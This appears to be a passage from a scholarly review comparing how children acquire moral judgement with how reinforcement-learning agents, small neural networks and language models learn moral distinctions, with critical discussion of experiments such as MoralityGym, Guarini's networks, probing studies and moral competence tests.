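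Their simulated world contains a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick and eat any fruit, from trees or shrubs, but can't tell red from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. It can show which fruit it needs by trying to pick it. The tall agent helps by picking that fruit and dropping it for the short agent. The experimenters made helping a greater sacrifice by putting a desert between the red and the yellow fruit, because the tall agent can't eat while crossing it.

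They gave the tall agent a reason to help by changing its reward:

$$r'_{\text{tall}} = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(R_{\text{tall}} - R_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

Here $R$ is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count for progressively less, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the tall agent is penalized for being ahead. If it is ahead by 8, it loses 6 points at each step when $\beta = 0.75$ and 2 points when $\beta = 0.25$.

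Mao and colleagues trained agents with deserts of up to 15 squares and tested them with deserts of up to 20. As the desert grew, the agent with $\beta = 0.75$ kept helping more than the one with $\beta = 0.5$, and the one with $\beta = 0.25$ stopped altogether. This is expected, because the agent with $\beta = 0.75$ receives the largest penalty for not helping. The experimenters built concern for others into the reward, so the result doesn't explain how anyone acquires it. This concern is also odd, because the tall agent could reduce its penalty by eating less, which wouldn't help the short agent.

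An agent might keep helping because it is inflexible about everything, so Mao and colleagues say that a fair comparison also needs a morally neutral behaviour, where the agent should respond to cost in the normal way. They didn't run that comparison, and they doubt that their agents would behave differently if the short agent weren't there.

Even with the comparison, the test would measure the strength of a motive better than its kind. A child who is terrified of her father may keep his rules even when she has to give up a great deal to do so. To tell her apart from a child who cares about the victim, researchers need to remove the threat, as the interviewer does by supposing that the teacher allows hitting. They could use the two tests together. Mao and colleagues took their idea partly from experiments in which toddlers left an attractive toy to help an adult, so researchers could also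 vary how much children have to give up.

### Points for obeying moral rules

A designer can also penalize an agent directly for breaking a moral rule. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 simulated dilemmas based on the trolley problem. The agent gets 100 points for reaching a goal, loses one at each step, and loses 100 if it is harmed. A separate score measures how well it follows a ranked list of norms.

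In one problem, the agent can do nothing and let five people die, throw a switch so that three die, or push one person to his death and save the rest. In the paper's example, a norm against personally harming someone has a weight of 200, and a norm to minimise deaths has a weight of 1. Pushing then scores 0.004, throwing the switch 0.997 and doing nothing 0.995. This is the ranking the designer intended, but the two extra deaths from doing nothing lower the score by only 0.002.

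During training, the best agent in the tests lost reward for breaking the norms. In one problem that involved self-sacrifice, it scored 0.996, far above the 0.192 of an agent trained only to reach the goal, but only slightly above the 0.955 of an agent that chose its actions at random. In another problem, the best agent scored 0.786 and the random agent scored 0.051, so training did sometimes make a large difference.

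The agents in MoralityGym learned that certain acts lose them points, which is what critics say reward learning teaches. The designers chose and ranked the norms, and Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that they left out emotion, development and social context. MoralityGym tests moral performance and was not meant to explain how a child learns.

### Learning to punish

In these worlds the program applies the penalties, but people in a nursery or a village punish one another and have to learn how. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how groups of agents learn this and found that an apparently pointless rule can help. An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), describes the simulation in detail.

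Eight agents gather berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous and reduces the value of every later berry to 1 point, but only after a delay of 100 time steps. By then, the agent has usually eaten many other berries and is unlikely to work out which one poisoned it. Agents can also fire a punishing beam, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

The experimenters compared three conditions. One had no rules. Another had a taboo on the poisonous berry. Any agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and hitting an agent marked in this way with the beam earned 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The third kept this taboo and added one on a harmless berry.

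Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one taboo, they first became good at punishing marked agents and then learned to avoid the taboo berry. With two, they avoided the poison better still, and later in training they ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though there were twice as many kinds. This is probably because the second, pointless taboo gave them more practice at punishing and at recognising violations. Some groups with one taboo also relapsed into punishing agents that had broken no taboo, but no group with two did. However, punishing lowered scores, and the pointless taboo raised the group's total score only during the middle part of training.

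Köster and colleagues suggest that such agents can model how social norms form. That claim goes further than the 2020 experiment supports, because the program fixed which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing violators. The experiment shows one way a group could learn to enforce norms it already has.

It also models a learner less discerning than a four-year-old. The agents treat both taboos as the same kind of rule, which is why practice with one carries over to the other. The useful taboo is also more like a rule against touching a hot stove than a moral rule, since eating the poisonous berry harms only the eater. Still, the result suggests that psychologists could study whether children who grow up with many arbitrary rules become better at enforcing the useful ones.

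Another difference between these agents and children is that the agents earn 15 points for punishing a violation, while the three-year-olds who protested when a puppet played the daxing game wrongly gained nothing. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that a reward might come from people's general liking for what is familiar and dislike of surprises. Most behaviour that people approve of is familiar, so someone who sees an unusual act feels bad and becomes less friendly to whoever did it. This may explain a good deal of everyday disapproval, including the protests about daxing. It explains objections to hitting less well, because it implies that a child who sees fights every day should stop objecting to them.

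### Altruism inferred from how people play

The tall agent's designers gave it its concern for the short one. An agent could instead learn such concern from people through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain their behaviour. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' program did much the same with simulated villagers. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom described themselves as White and 110 as Latino.

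Participants played a cooking game in which they had a minute to make as many onion soups as possible. In the first round, a second chef, which they didn't know was a program, had to walk farther for onions and asked for help when passing between the kitchens. Participants could help by putting an onion on a bridge, which left them less time for their own soup. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. In a later round, participants played on the side with the longer walk, and those who got help roughly doubled their sharing afterwards.

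The difference between the groups is real but small compared with the differences within them. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing, so it would be wrong to say that the resulting agents learned two cultures.

Oliveira and colleagues trained the agents on the moments between a participant picking up an onion and putting it down. The 2023 version had 2,958 of these, and 476 ended with the participant giving the onion away. A neural network then learned to assign rewards to situations described by 18 numbers, including where the chef was standing and whether the other chef had an onion. The network trained on Latino participants gave a higher value to the other chef having an onion than the other network did. The difference in altruism between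 the two agents persisted in six new kitchen layouts without further training.

The researchers also applied the learned values to a different problem, in which an agent repeatedly decides whether to give money to a poorer one. The agent based on Latino participants donated more. But the researchers did the hardest part of this generalisation by hand, by replacing "the other agent has an onion" with "the other agent has the resource". They have not yet tested whether the two groups of people differ in the same way when giving away money.

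This is closer than the fruit-picking agents to a model of how children acquire concern for others, because the agent learns its level of concern from observed behaviour. But its designers set it up to adopt whatever values it infers, so it would learn selfishness just as readily from selfish players. Oliveira and colleagues warn that such a system could also pick up a community's prejudices.

It is also unclear what the agent has come to value. The participants may have wanted to help, to look helpful, or just to respond to a signal on the screen, and the recordings of their play don't show which. One could test the agent by moving the other chef's onions next to the stove, where help would be pointless. An agent that cared about the other chef would then stop helping, while one that had merely learned to value onions on the bridge would keep putting them there.

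## Moral learning as pattern recognition in small neural networks

Children also learn from hearing adults call some things naughty and other things fine. A small neural network can learn from labelled cases like these without trying any action or being given a rule. In the 1990s and 2000s, before large networks trained on text existed, some philosophers thought small networks showed what moral knowledge is. Psychologists later used a small network to explain why infants might prefer those who help others.

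### How a network goes beyond its examples

The simplest network has a single output unit. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a connection weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

If $t$ is the correct label and $\eta$ a small learning rate, training changes each weight like this:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(t - y)\,x_i$$

This resembles the rule for cached values, but the error is now the distance from a label instead of from a reward.

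Suppose 1 means "naughty" and 0 means "fine", the learning rate is 0.25, and the weights start at 0. One input records whether somebody cries, and another whether a child's hands touch someone. Hitting has both features and the label 1. The network's output is 0, so both weights rise to 0.25. Patting involves only hands and has the label 0. The output of 0.25 is too high, so the weight for hands falls to about 0.19. After many repetitions, the weight for hands approaches 0 and the weight for crying approaches 1. The network will then label biting naughty, although its training included no biting. It stores only the two weights and was never given the rule that making people cry is naughty.

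A second input can record whether the teacher forbids the act. If the teacher forbids exactly the acts that make children cry, the two inputs always occur together and end up with weights of 0.5 each. Hitting with the teacher's permission then scores 0.5, halfway between naughty and fine. If the training also includes eating snacks on the floor, which is forbidden and naughty but makes nobody cry, the weight for forbidding rises to 1 and the weight for crying falls to 0, so hitting with permission counts as fine.

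To match the four-year-old's judgments, the network needs training examples in which people object to hitting that nobody had forbidden. It also needs an output capped at 1, so that an act can be naughty for two reasons without scoring 2. With these changes, it rates hitting as naughty even with permission, and eating a permitted snack as acceptable. The same learning procedure can therefore give opposite answers, depending on the examples and on which input features the modeller chooses.

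### Churchland's case against rules

Larger networks have layers of hidden units between input and output, and training can make these units respond to combinations of features that nobody specified. In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland describes a network that identifies emotions from pictures of faces. It has 4,096 input units for the picture, 80 hidden units and five output units for the emotions. Training adjusts the 327,680 connections between the input and hidden units until the hidden units respond mostly to the mouth and eyebrows.

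Churchland thinks people recognise moral situations in the same way. Experience gradually builds prototypes, or patterns for typical situations, and the brain matches each new situation to the closest one. An eight-year-old who watches Johnny sneak a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael sees a theft. She immediately expects Michael to be upset, and knows that she could tell Johnny off or call the teacher. If Michael stole the banana from Johnny earlier, she has applied the wrong prototype and needs to see the situation differently.

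Churchland gives several reasons for denying that this skill is based on rules. Chimpanzees and wolves maintain a social order without language to state rules in. After a stroke, his relative Aunt Betty could no longer use or understand language, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. Basketball players can't put most of their skill into instructions, and nobody could search thousands of instructions fast enough during a game. A congressman who defended displaying the Ten Commandments in a courthouse could name only three of them on television.

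These are good reasons to doubt that people consult a list of sentences before they act, but they are weaker evidence against rules that people follow without being able to state them, as speakers follow the rules of grammar. Aunt Betty's case also shows less about how people learn moral skills than about what they can do after learning them, because she acquired hers while she could still talk and may have needed language to do so.

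### Guarini's cases of killing and letting die

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested the idea on actual networks. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early experiment with 22 training cases. Guarini labelled a case in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved as permissible, and one in which Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money as impermissible. The network did fairly well on 38 further cases, but it could become biased for or against one sex unless the training cases showed Jack and Jill doing the same things.

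For a later version, published in 2013, Guarini used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Each case described who did what to whom, with motives and consequences drawn from a short list. The network received a case one phrase at a time through eight input units. It had 24 hidden units, and another 24 units that stored a copy of the hidden units' previous state so it could combine each phrase with the ones before. Guarini trained its one output unit to give 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. The network learned much better when he gave it a target at each stage of a case rather than only at the end.

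Some of the cases resemble Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. The training set contained four cases of letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, labelled permissible, and four of killing someone for the same reason, labelled impermissible. The test set contained 33 of each kind, and the network classified every case of letting die as permissible and every case of killing as impermissible.

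Guarini wanted to know whether such a network supports moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on principles. Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, had suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles.

To find out what the network had learned, Guarini tested parts of cases separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, though it had never trained on that case alone. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless filler and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. It classified killing to escape a burden as impermissible, but its hidden units represented that case as closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini's explanation is that killing counts against an act and escaping a burden counts in its favour in both the hidden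 units and the output, but their relative weights differ between the two.

Guarini describes the network as containing contributory standards. Under such a standard, a feature counts for or against an act, though other features may outweigh it. "Killing is wrong", in this sense, is compatible with permitting killing in self-defence. Guarini also argues that if features had no general tendency to count for or against acts, a learner would have to store each case separately and could not judge new ones. Dancy accepts such default tendencies but thinks that context can reverse them, and he denies that anyone can turn them into principles. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini questions whether Dancy's view can explain why some cases are more similar than others.

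Guarini's networks show that a system can use something like a principle without being able to state it, which weakens Dancy's suggestion. But they are poor evidence about which principles people have, if any. Guarini chose the phrases and labels himself, so the regularities were already in the data for the network to find. The network also has about 800 connections to fit to 59 cases, so many different settings of the connections would fit the cases. Another network with equally good answers might organise the cases differently.

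### Learning from typical behaviour

Don Howard and Ioan Muntean proposed a more ambitious learner in *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*. Their agent starts with some dispositions and learns from data on how people typically behave. It learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. In a new situation, it should predict behaviour consistent with the data. Howard and Muntean suggest building it by neuroevolution, in which a program generates many networks, keeps the ones that perform best, and varies them to make the next generation.

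Neuroevolution can keep the networks that best fit the data, so it doesn't need a measure of which network is "most moral". But then the agent's idea of right depends on what people typically do. A learner that saw only how young children divide stickers would have no reason to think that keeping more was wrong, although the children say they should share equally. Neuroevolution is also an odd model of a child, because it improves a population by selection, whereas a child learns within her own lifetime.

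### A network that prefers helpers

In *Moral masters or moral apprentices?*, Benton and Lapan (2022) tried to reproduce infants' reported preference for helpers with a network that learns associations between events and has no built-in moral core. This is the most direct attempt to use a small network to explain a finding about children.

In their account, babies have already seen many concordant actions, in which one agent's behaviour matches another's, and many discordant ones, in which it doesn't. From these they learn what Benton and Lapan call a second-order correlation, which links one regularity to another. For example, a baby may notice that people who copy her movements also tend to respond when she babbles. She then expects agents that act in concert with others to be more capable of interaction than agents that don't. In the hill show, the helper moves uphill, as the climber is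 trying to do, while the hinderer pushes the other way. A baby with this expectation could reach for the helper because it looks like a better partner for interaction, without judging that it did anything good.

Benton and Lapan ran five simulations and report that the network accounts for the pattern of results in four studies from Kiley Hamlin's research group:

- In the 2007 hill show, infants chose the helper.
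- In a 2011 study, they preferred puppets that helped to open a box or returned a dropped ball.
- In a 2013 study, eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that had tried to help, even if it had failed.
- In another 2011 study, eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that took a ball away from a character that had earlier hindered someone.

The last result is the hardest for this account to explain. A learner that favoured any agent acting in concert with its partner would prefer the puppet that gave the ball back. To match the infants, the network has to carry over information from the earlier scene. The strength of the explanation therefore depends on how good the reason is for thinking that infants carry over the same information.

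All four results were known before Benton and Lapan built the network, and a moral core would explain them too. Better evidence would come from cases where the two accounts predict different results. If Benton and Lapan are right, infants should prefer an agent that acts in concert with another even when it helps nobody. They cite experiments by Lindsey Powell and Elizabeth Spelke that fit this prediction. Infants of four to five and a half months looked longer at characters that copied another's jump and sound than at characters that made the same jump with a different sound. In a version of the hill show, 12-month-olds reached for a character that imitated the climber, even when its actions were not social.

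The account also implies that infants should lose their preference if the helper achieves the other agent's goal by moving quite differently. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, accepts that the earlier shows confounded helping with imitation, but argues that infants use their understanding of goals. If so, the network leaves out part of what infants respond to. According to Vanderbilt Kennedy Center's *Deon T. Benton, Ph.D*, Benton derives predictions from his models and then tests them in experiments with infants and children.

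### After the failed replication

ManyBabies 4 did not find a preference for the helper, which is a problem for Benton and Lapan as well as for believers in a moral core. The helper in that show also moved with the climber, so infants who had learned to favour concordant action should have reached for it.

If the original finding was a false positive, the network reproduced a preference that infants don't have. That would be worrying, because a model that can match a false result could probably match many others. But if infants do have the preference and the films in the replication were poor, the network could still be useful, because a researcher could vary the speed or clarity of the events it receives and see whether its preference disappears under the same conditions as the infants' does.

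The study of newborns raises a different difficulty, because five days leave little time for the extensive experience that Benton and Lapan's explanation requires. If newborns do prefer to watch one ball help another, they may have an unlearned liking for agents that move together. Benton and Lapan would then be right about what attracts infants but wrong that the attraction is learned.

One part of their argument doesn't depend on the replication. The network shows how a preference for helpers could arise without an innate moral core, so even a well-established preference would not by itself show that infants have one. The simulation probably supports little beyond that at present. It also explains little about older children, since a preference for agents that act in concert doesn't account for how a four-year-old knows that a teacher can permit snacks on the floor but can't make hitting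 right.

### When two judgements conflict

Children learn not only to recognise kinds of situation but also to revise their moral judgements when these conflict. Suppose a girl thinks it is fine to leave a slow boy out of a game, but complains when older children leave her out. If her mother asks what the difference is and the girl can't find one, she may change her mind about the boy. To do this, she has to compare the two judgements, see that they conflict, and decide which to give up.

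Guarini's network classified killing to escape a burden as impermissible even though its hidden units placed the case nearer to the permissible ones, and it had no means of detecting this mismatch. Wallach reports that Guarini's earlier network couldn't give reasons for its classifications, and that Guarini considered this ability essential for more developed artificial moral agents. Guarini later suggested that a separate, more reflective system could read the similarities between cases off the hidden units and use them in argument.

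The network has a related difficulty with new concepts. Guarini observes that someone may see nothing in common between rape and slavery except that both are wrong, until she learns the concept of autonomy and sees that both violate it. Her view of many cases may then change suddenly, whereas the network would need further training on cases that mention autonomy. Similarly, a child who learns in one conversation that words can hurt people may immediately see a week of teasing differently.

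Churchland's partial answer is that people who disagree about morals seldom settle anything by deducing conclusions from rules. In the dispute over abortion, for example, each side tries to get the other to see the early fetus as more like a person or more like a cluster of cells. This fairly describes many arguments, and perhaps the girl's conversation with her mother. But even there, the mother changes what her daughter sees by asking a question, which the daughter could not consider without language.

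In *Connectionism, Moral Cognition, and Collaborative Problem Solving* (1996), the philosopher Andy Clark agrees with Churchland that people don't store their moral knowledge as a list of rules. But he thinks Churchland underrates public language, which lets people state a problem, hear how it looks to someone else, and work out an arrangement they can all accept. Clark sees these exchanges as part of moral skill, and rules as tools people use in them.

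Symbols can also help an individual step back from a situation. Clark discusses an experiment by Sarah Boysen and colleagues in which a chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of treats, and the dish it chose went to another animal. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount, so they kept getting less. When the experimenters replaced the treats with numerals the chimpanzees had already learned, the chimpanzees managed to point to the smaller number. A rule such as "take turns" may similarly help a child who is staring at a toy.

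The interview about hitting also depends on language, because the four-year-old has to imagine a teacher who allows it, and she has probably never seen one. Aunt Betty might have stopped a fight as quickly as anyone, but nobody could have asked her about an imaginary teacher. To model the child's answer, a researcher would need a learner that can take in the question in words, apply what it has learned from real fights to the imagined case, and revise its answers if somebody points out that they conflict.

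## Language models as learners of morality from text

A language model can read the interviewer's question about hitting, including the part about the imaginary teacher, and answer it in words. It sees only text during pretraining, so any moral distinctions it learns at that stage must be recoverable from what people have written. This leaves open whether a child could recover them from the talk she hears, and whether she actually learns them that way.

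In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks it is clear that some deep moral understanding comes from learning to predict the next word of internet text. He also finds this puzzling, because the text contains so much bad moral reasoning. Part of the explanation may be that people argue with each other in writing, and a system that predicts an argument well must also predict its better side.

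### Reading a network with a probe

Inside a language model, each layer turns a sentence into a list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on those numbers. If $h$ is the list for one sentence, the probe computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and labels the sentence "moral" if $s$ is above zero. Training the probe adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model alone. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, that layer contains information about the label.

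A probe can detect moral information in a language model's activations that the model may not use to produce its output. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the moral label. For example, the word "betrayed" seldom occurs in harmless sentences, so a probe that seems to recognize betrayal may be detecting only that word.

### Moral words first, context later

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed a small language model, OLMo-2 1B, at 37 points in its pretraining, which is the nearest equivalent to following one child. The model's developers had published the copies used, which ranged from the untrained network to step 36,000. By then the model had processed about 76 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

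Some test sentences differed in one morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Others kept the verb and changed a milder detail. In one pair, a girl lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, a man gives his last loaf to a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. Two further sets, on pleasant and unpleasant adjectives and on grammar, served as comparisons.

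| What differs within a pair | Accuracy from counting words alone | Step at which the probe reached 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| A pleasant or unpleasant adjective | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| The moral point of the act in context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The order in the third column may reflect the difficulty of the tests rather than a timetable of moral development. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the probes succeeded on the sets in exactly the order of how easy the sets are to solve by counting words. The figure of 5,000 steps is an average over four ways of dividing the sentences into training and test sets, which gave results between 4,000 and 7,000.

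A transfer test gives better evidence that the network represents context. The 200 context pairs fall into four kinds, depending on whether the motive, the person affected, the consequence or someone's role makes the difference. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. On the fully trained model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for a classifier that only counts words. This transfer appeared between steps 2,000 and 9,000 of the model's training and then held steady.

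Reblitz-Richardson didn't run three standard checks: testing the probe on moral words left out of its training, on paraphrases, and on sentences with words swapped to mislead it. The paper argues that the transfer test is stricter than all three together. The transfer test does overlap considerably with the first check, but a probe could still depend on how the sentences are phrased, and the paper leaves paraphrases to future work. A probe might also be tracking how unpleasant a word is, since "humiliate" and "guilty" are unpleasant even out of context. The pair about the loaf is evidence against this explanation, because its more pleasant word, "wealthy", goes with the less admirable gift. More such pairs would help settle the question.

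The same method could test for something like young children's tendency to judge an act by the damage it does. Fifty of the pairs differ in motive and fifty in consequences, so a researcher could check whether the network learns to distinguish the consequence pairs first.

In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson further trained three versions of the copy saved at step 1,000. One was trained on fables and fairy tales, one on Darwin, and one on half a million tokens of maxims such as "Stealing is wrong". Probes scored about 75% on all three. But when random noise was added to the networks' activity, the probe failed soonest on the version trained on maxims. After a correction for differences in scale, the gap between maxims and stories was only just distinguishable from zero. The version trained on Darwin did about as well as the one trained on fables, so the maxims probably did worse because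 they were repetitive, and the result doesn't show that children need stories.

### Before and after post-training

OLMo's saved copies had been through pretraining only, whereas the language models that most people talk to have also been through post-training. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven language models before and after post-training. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity over short descriptions of violations, did the same for a contrasting set, and took the difference:

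$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{concern}} - \bar{h}_{\text{contrast}}$$

This gives a direction in the network's activity. One of the contrasting sets, included because of Elliot Turiel's work, described breaches of mere convention.

Yu and colleagues found that these directions separate moral concerns in a way that matches human judgements. This structure forms during pretraining, before anyone has rated the model's answers, and post-training changes parts of it.

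They also tested whether the directions affect what a model does, which a probe can't show. While a model was answering, they added a multiple of the direction to its activity:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The model's answers on the matching concern shifted predictably. This is good evidence that the directions can influence answers, but it doesn't show how much they contribute when nobody interferes.

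Yu and colleagues think the separation supports the view that morality has several distinct parts, rather than the view that it is all about harm. That conclusion seems premature, because people use different words to write about cheating and desecration. A language model would probably separate the two topics even if every writer condemned both as harmful.

The four-year-old distinguishes hitting from bad table manners by whether a teacher's permission can make them acceptable, and a model could separate descriptions of the two without drawing that distinction. To test for it, a researcher could compare a model's internal activity on "The teacher allowed hitting, so he hit her" with its activity on a matching sentence about snacks, then check whether altering that activity changes the model's verdict. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* reports that raters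 preferred a language model's responses to people's by a larger margin for moral transgressions than for conventional ones. But the raters were judging the quality of the responses, and a model could write well about both kinds of transgression without treating permission differently in the two cases.

### Answers at Kohlberg's highest stages

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 fully trained language models six moral dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma. They sorted more than 600 answers into Lawrence Kohlberg's stages, which run from fear of punishment (stage 1) to universal principles (stage 6). Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% in the human reference data, where half of all answers were at stage 4. Even the lowest-scoring model averaged 5. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as moral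 philosophers, made no significant difference.

Some models also gave reasons from stage 5 or 6 for choices that the researchers placed at stage 3 or 4. Kasat and colleagues conclude that language models practise "moral ventriloquism". On this view, post-training teaches them to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally leads to such reasoning.

The evidence about development is weak because it compares finished models of different sizes, which are not stages of one learner. Ministral 8B, one of the smallest, is not an early version of a model thirty times its size. Kohlberg's claim was about the order in which a single person changes. To test it on a language model, researchers would have to give the dilemmas to copies of the model saved during training, such as OLMo's.

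The study also probably cannot trace the pattern to post-training, since it did not test models that had only been pretrained. Kasat and colleagues offer a partial substitute, a model tuned for writing code, which they say had less moral post-training and got lower stage scores. But its average score was 5.33, higher than those of six of the other twelve models.

The measurements have problems too. Language models did the scoring, and three of them gave similar averages, but all three had the same general kind of post-training as the models they scored. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking the scores against human ones. They put 31% of the answers at stage 6, which Kohlberg's final manual left out. They cite the Moral Machine study as one source of their human reference, but that study didn't sort people into stages. According to *Robustness of large language models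 in moral judgements*, it gauged public opinion on what self-driving cars should do in an emergency.

The paper also gives incompatible figures for how far the models differ from people, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In one place the 13 models range from about 0.20 to 0.76, and in another all of them exceed 0.60. The percentages for all answers pooled together give about 0.36. The models' answers clearly don't resemble the human reference, but the reported size of the difference is unreliable.

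The mismatch between reasons and choices would be the most interesting result if it held up, because it bears on whether the stated reasons affect the model's choices. However, Kohlberg's stages apply to reasons, so to call a choice "stage 3" the researchers had to assume which reasons usually go with it. A more direct test would be to change a consideration that the model cites and check whether its choice changes.

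Language models of all sizes answer famous moral dilemmas in terms of rights and principles. They may simply have learned to do this from the large published literature on the Heinz dilemma, much of it by academics explaining what an answer at Kohlberg's stage 5 or 6 looks like.

### Testing for competence

In February 2026 Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues argued in *Nature* that existing tests can't show whether a language model is morally competent (described in UAB Reporter 2026, which May's university publishes). They distinguish moral competence from moral performance, and think evidence of competence would probably also be the best evidence that a system will keep performing well across many uses. This is plausible, since a system that relies on irrelevant reasons may go wrong when circumstances change.

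Haas and colleagues describe three challenges. One is imitation, because a language model's training text includes the questions that psychologists and philosophers ask, along with commentary on the answers. They therefore want new cases that are unlikely to be in the training text and for which familiar-sounding answers are wrong. One such case involves artificial insemination and the unusual family relations that could follow. A system that relied on resemblance to familiar cases might mistake it for incest.

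Another challenge is that many considerations can bear on a moral question, and context determines which ones matter. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong but usually fine when planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose varying many details of one scenario, some relevant and some not. A competent system should change its answer only in response to the relevant ones. They also propose varying the wording and format, because these can change a language model's answer. In one case, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

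The last challenge is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so there may be no single set of correct answers. Haas and colleagues say no clever test will solve this, and suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

The interview about hitting already varies details, such as whether the teacher allows it. But a language model could pass it by imitation, because descriptions of the interview, including the children's answers, have been in print for decades. A new version could be set on a planet where hitting is painless but humming causes terrible headaches. A learner that responds to harm should say that the teacher there can permit hitting but can't make humming all right. One that has only learned to say that hitting is wrong will get both answers wrong. The same questions would suit four-year-olds, though some of them might not pass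 either.

May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but allows that future ones might be. Lazar thinks the best current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and closer to some aspects of competence than most people believe. They disagree partly about what counts as evidence, since Lazar is impressed by the quality of the models' answers, while May wants to know what those answers depend on.

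### Noticing what matters

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. All but one used scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant features, and only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information. A child at nursery school, by contrast, has to pick out those features herself, for example by noticing a boy crying behind the coats while many other things are going on.

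Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six language models with people who had no training in philosophy. Everyone read the same cases and listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a verdict and named any missing information. Nearly 600 assessors then saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each count. From these choices, the researchers estimated a score $\beta$ for each source of answers, such that

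$$P(\text{assessor prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

with the score for ordinary people set at 0.

No model did significantly worse than people on any measure across 12 published cases. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for noticing moral features, so assessors would prefer its answers to a person's about 58% of the time. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that avoided loaded language and mixed the relevant details with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did significantly worse than people at noticing what mattered in these cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest, at −0.35, so assessors would prefer its answers about 41% of the time. The models did about as well as people at explaining why the features mattered and at reaching a verdict.

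This is suggestive, but the differences are modest, and the comparison favoured the humans because Kilov and colleagues used the best of several human answers to each case and the first answer from each model. All six models are also well behind today's. But GPT-4o, one of the models tested, helped rewrite the new cases, which may have made them easier for it. Professional philosophers did no better than other people, which could mean that philosophical training doesn't help with everyday cases or that the assessors couldn't recognise a better answer.

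Later work suggests that language models are better at the explicit part of the task than some tests imply. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) introduced a benchmark that assesses a model's moral reasoning as well as its conclusion. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed it and found that part of its sceptical result came from the wording and coverage of the marking scheme. According to the reanalysis, current models can identify the moral facts of a structured dilemma, turn them into considerations and weigh them sensibly, but they may still fail in messier settings, where they have to work out for themselves what matters.

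In a language model, the ability to explain a moral consideration may be separate from the ability to notice it. Children notice before they can explain, and toddlers look concerned for a victim long before they can say why. If newer models still explain considerations they fail to notice, that would be a reason to doubt that children and language models acquire moral competence by the same route.

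### Text compared with a child's experience

Even a small model is trained on far more language than a child hears. OLMo-2 1B had processed about two billion tokens by step 1,000, when a probe could pick out morally loaded words. Even at two tokens per word, a child who hears 11 million words a year, the highest of the estimates given earlier, would need nearly a century to hear as much, and nearly five centuries to match what the model had processed by step 5,000.

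Language models and children also learn from experience in different orders. Developers usually mix the text for pretraining, so a model may get a court judgment before a nursery rhyme. A child deals with her family before strangers and hears simple rules before exceptions. This difference could help researchers explain the order in which children learn moral distinctions. If a model trained on mixed text still learned some distinctions before others, and children learned them in the same order, that order might come from the difficulty of the distinctions and depend little on how adults introduce them.

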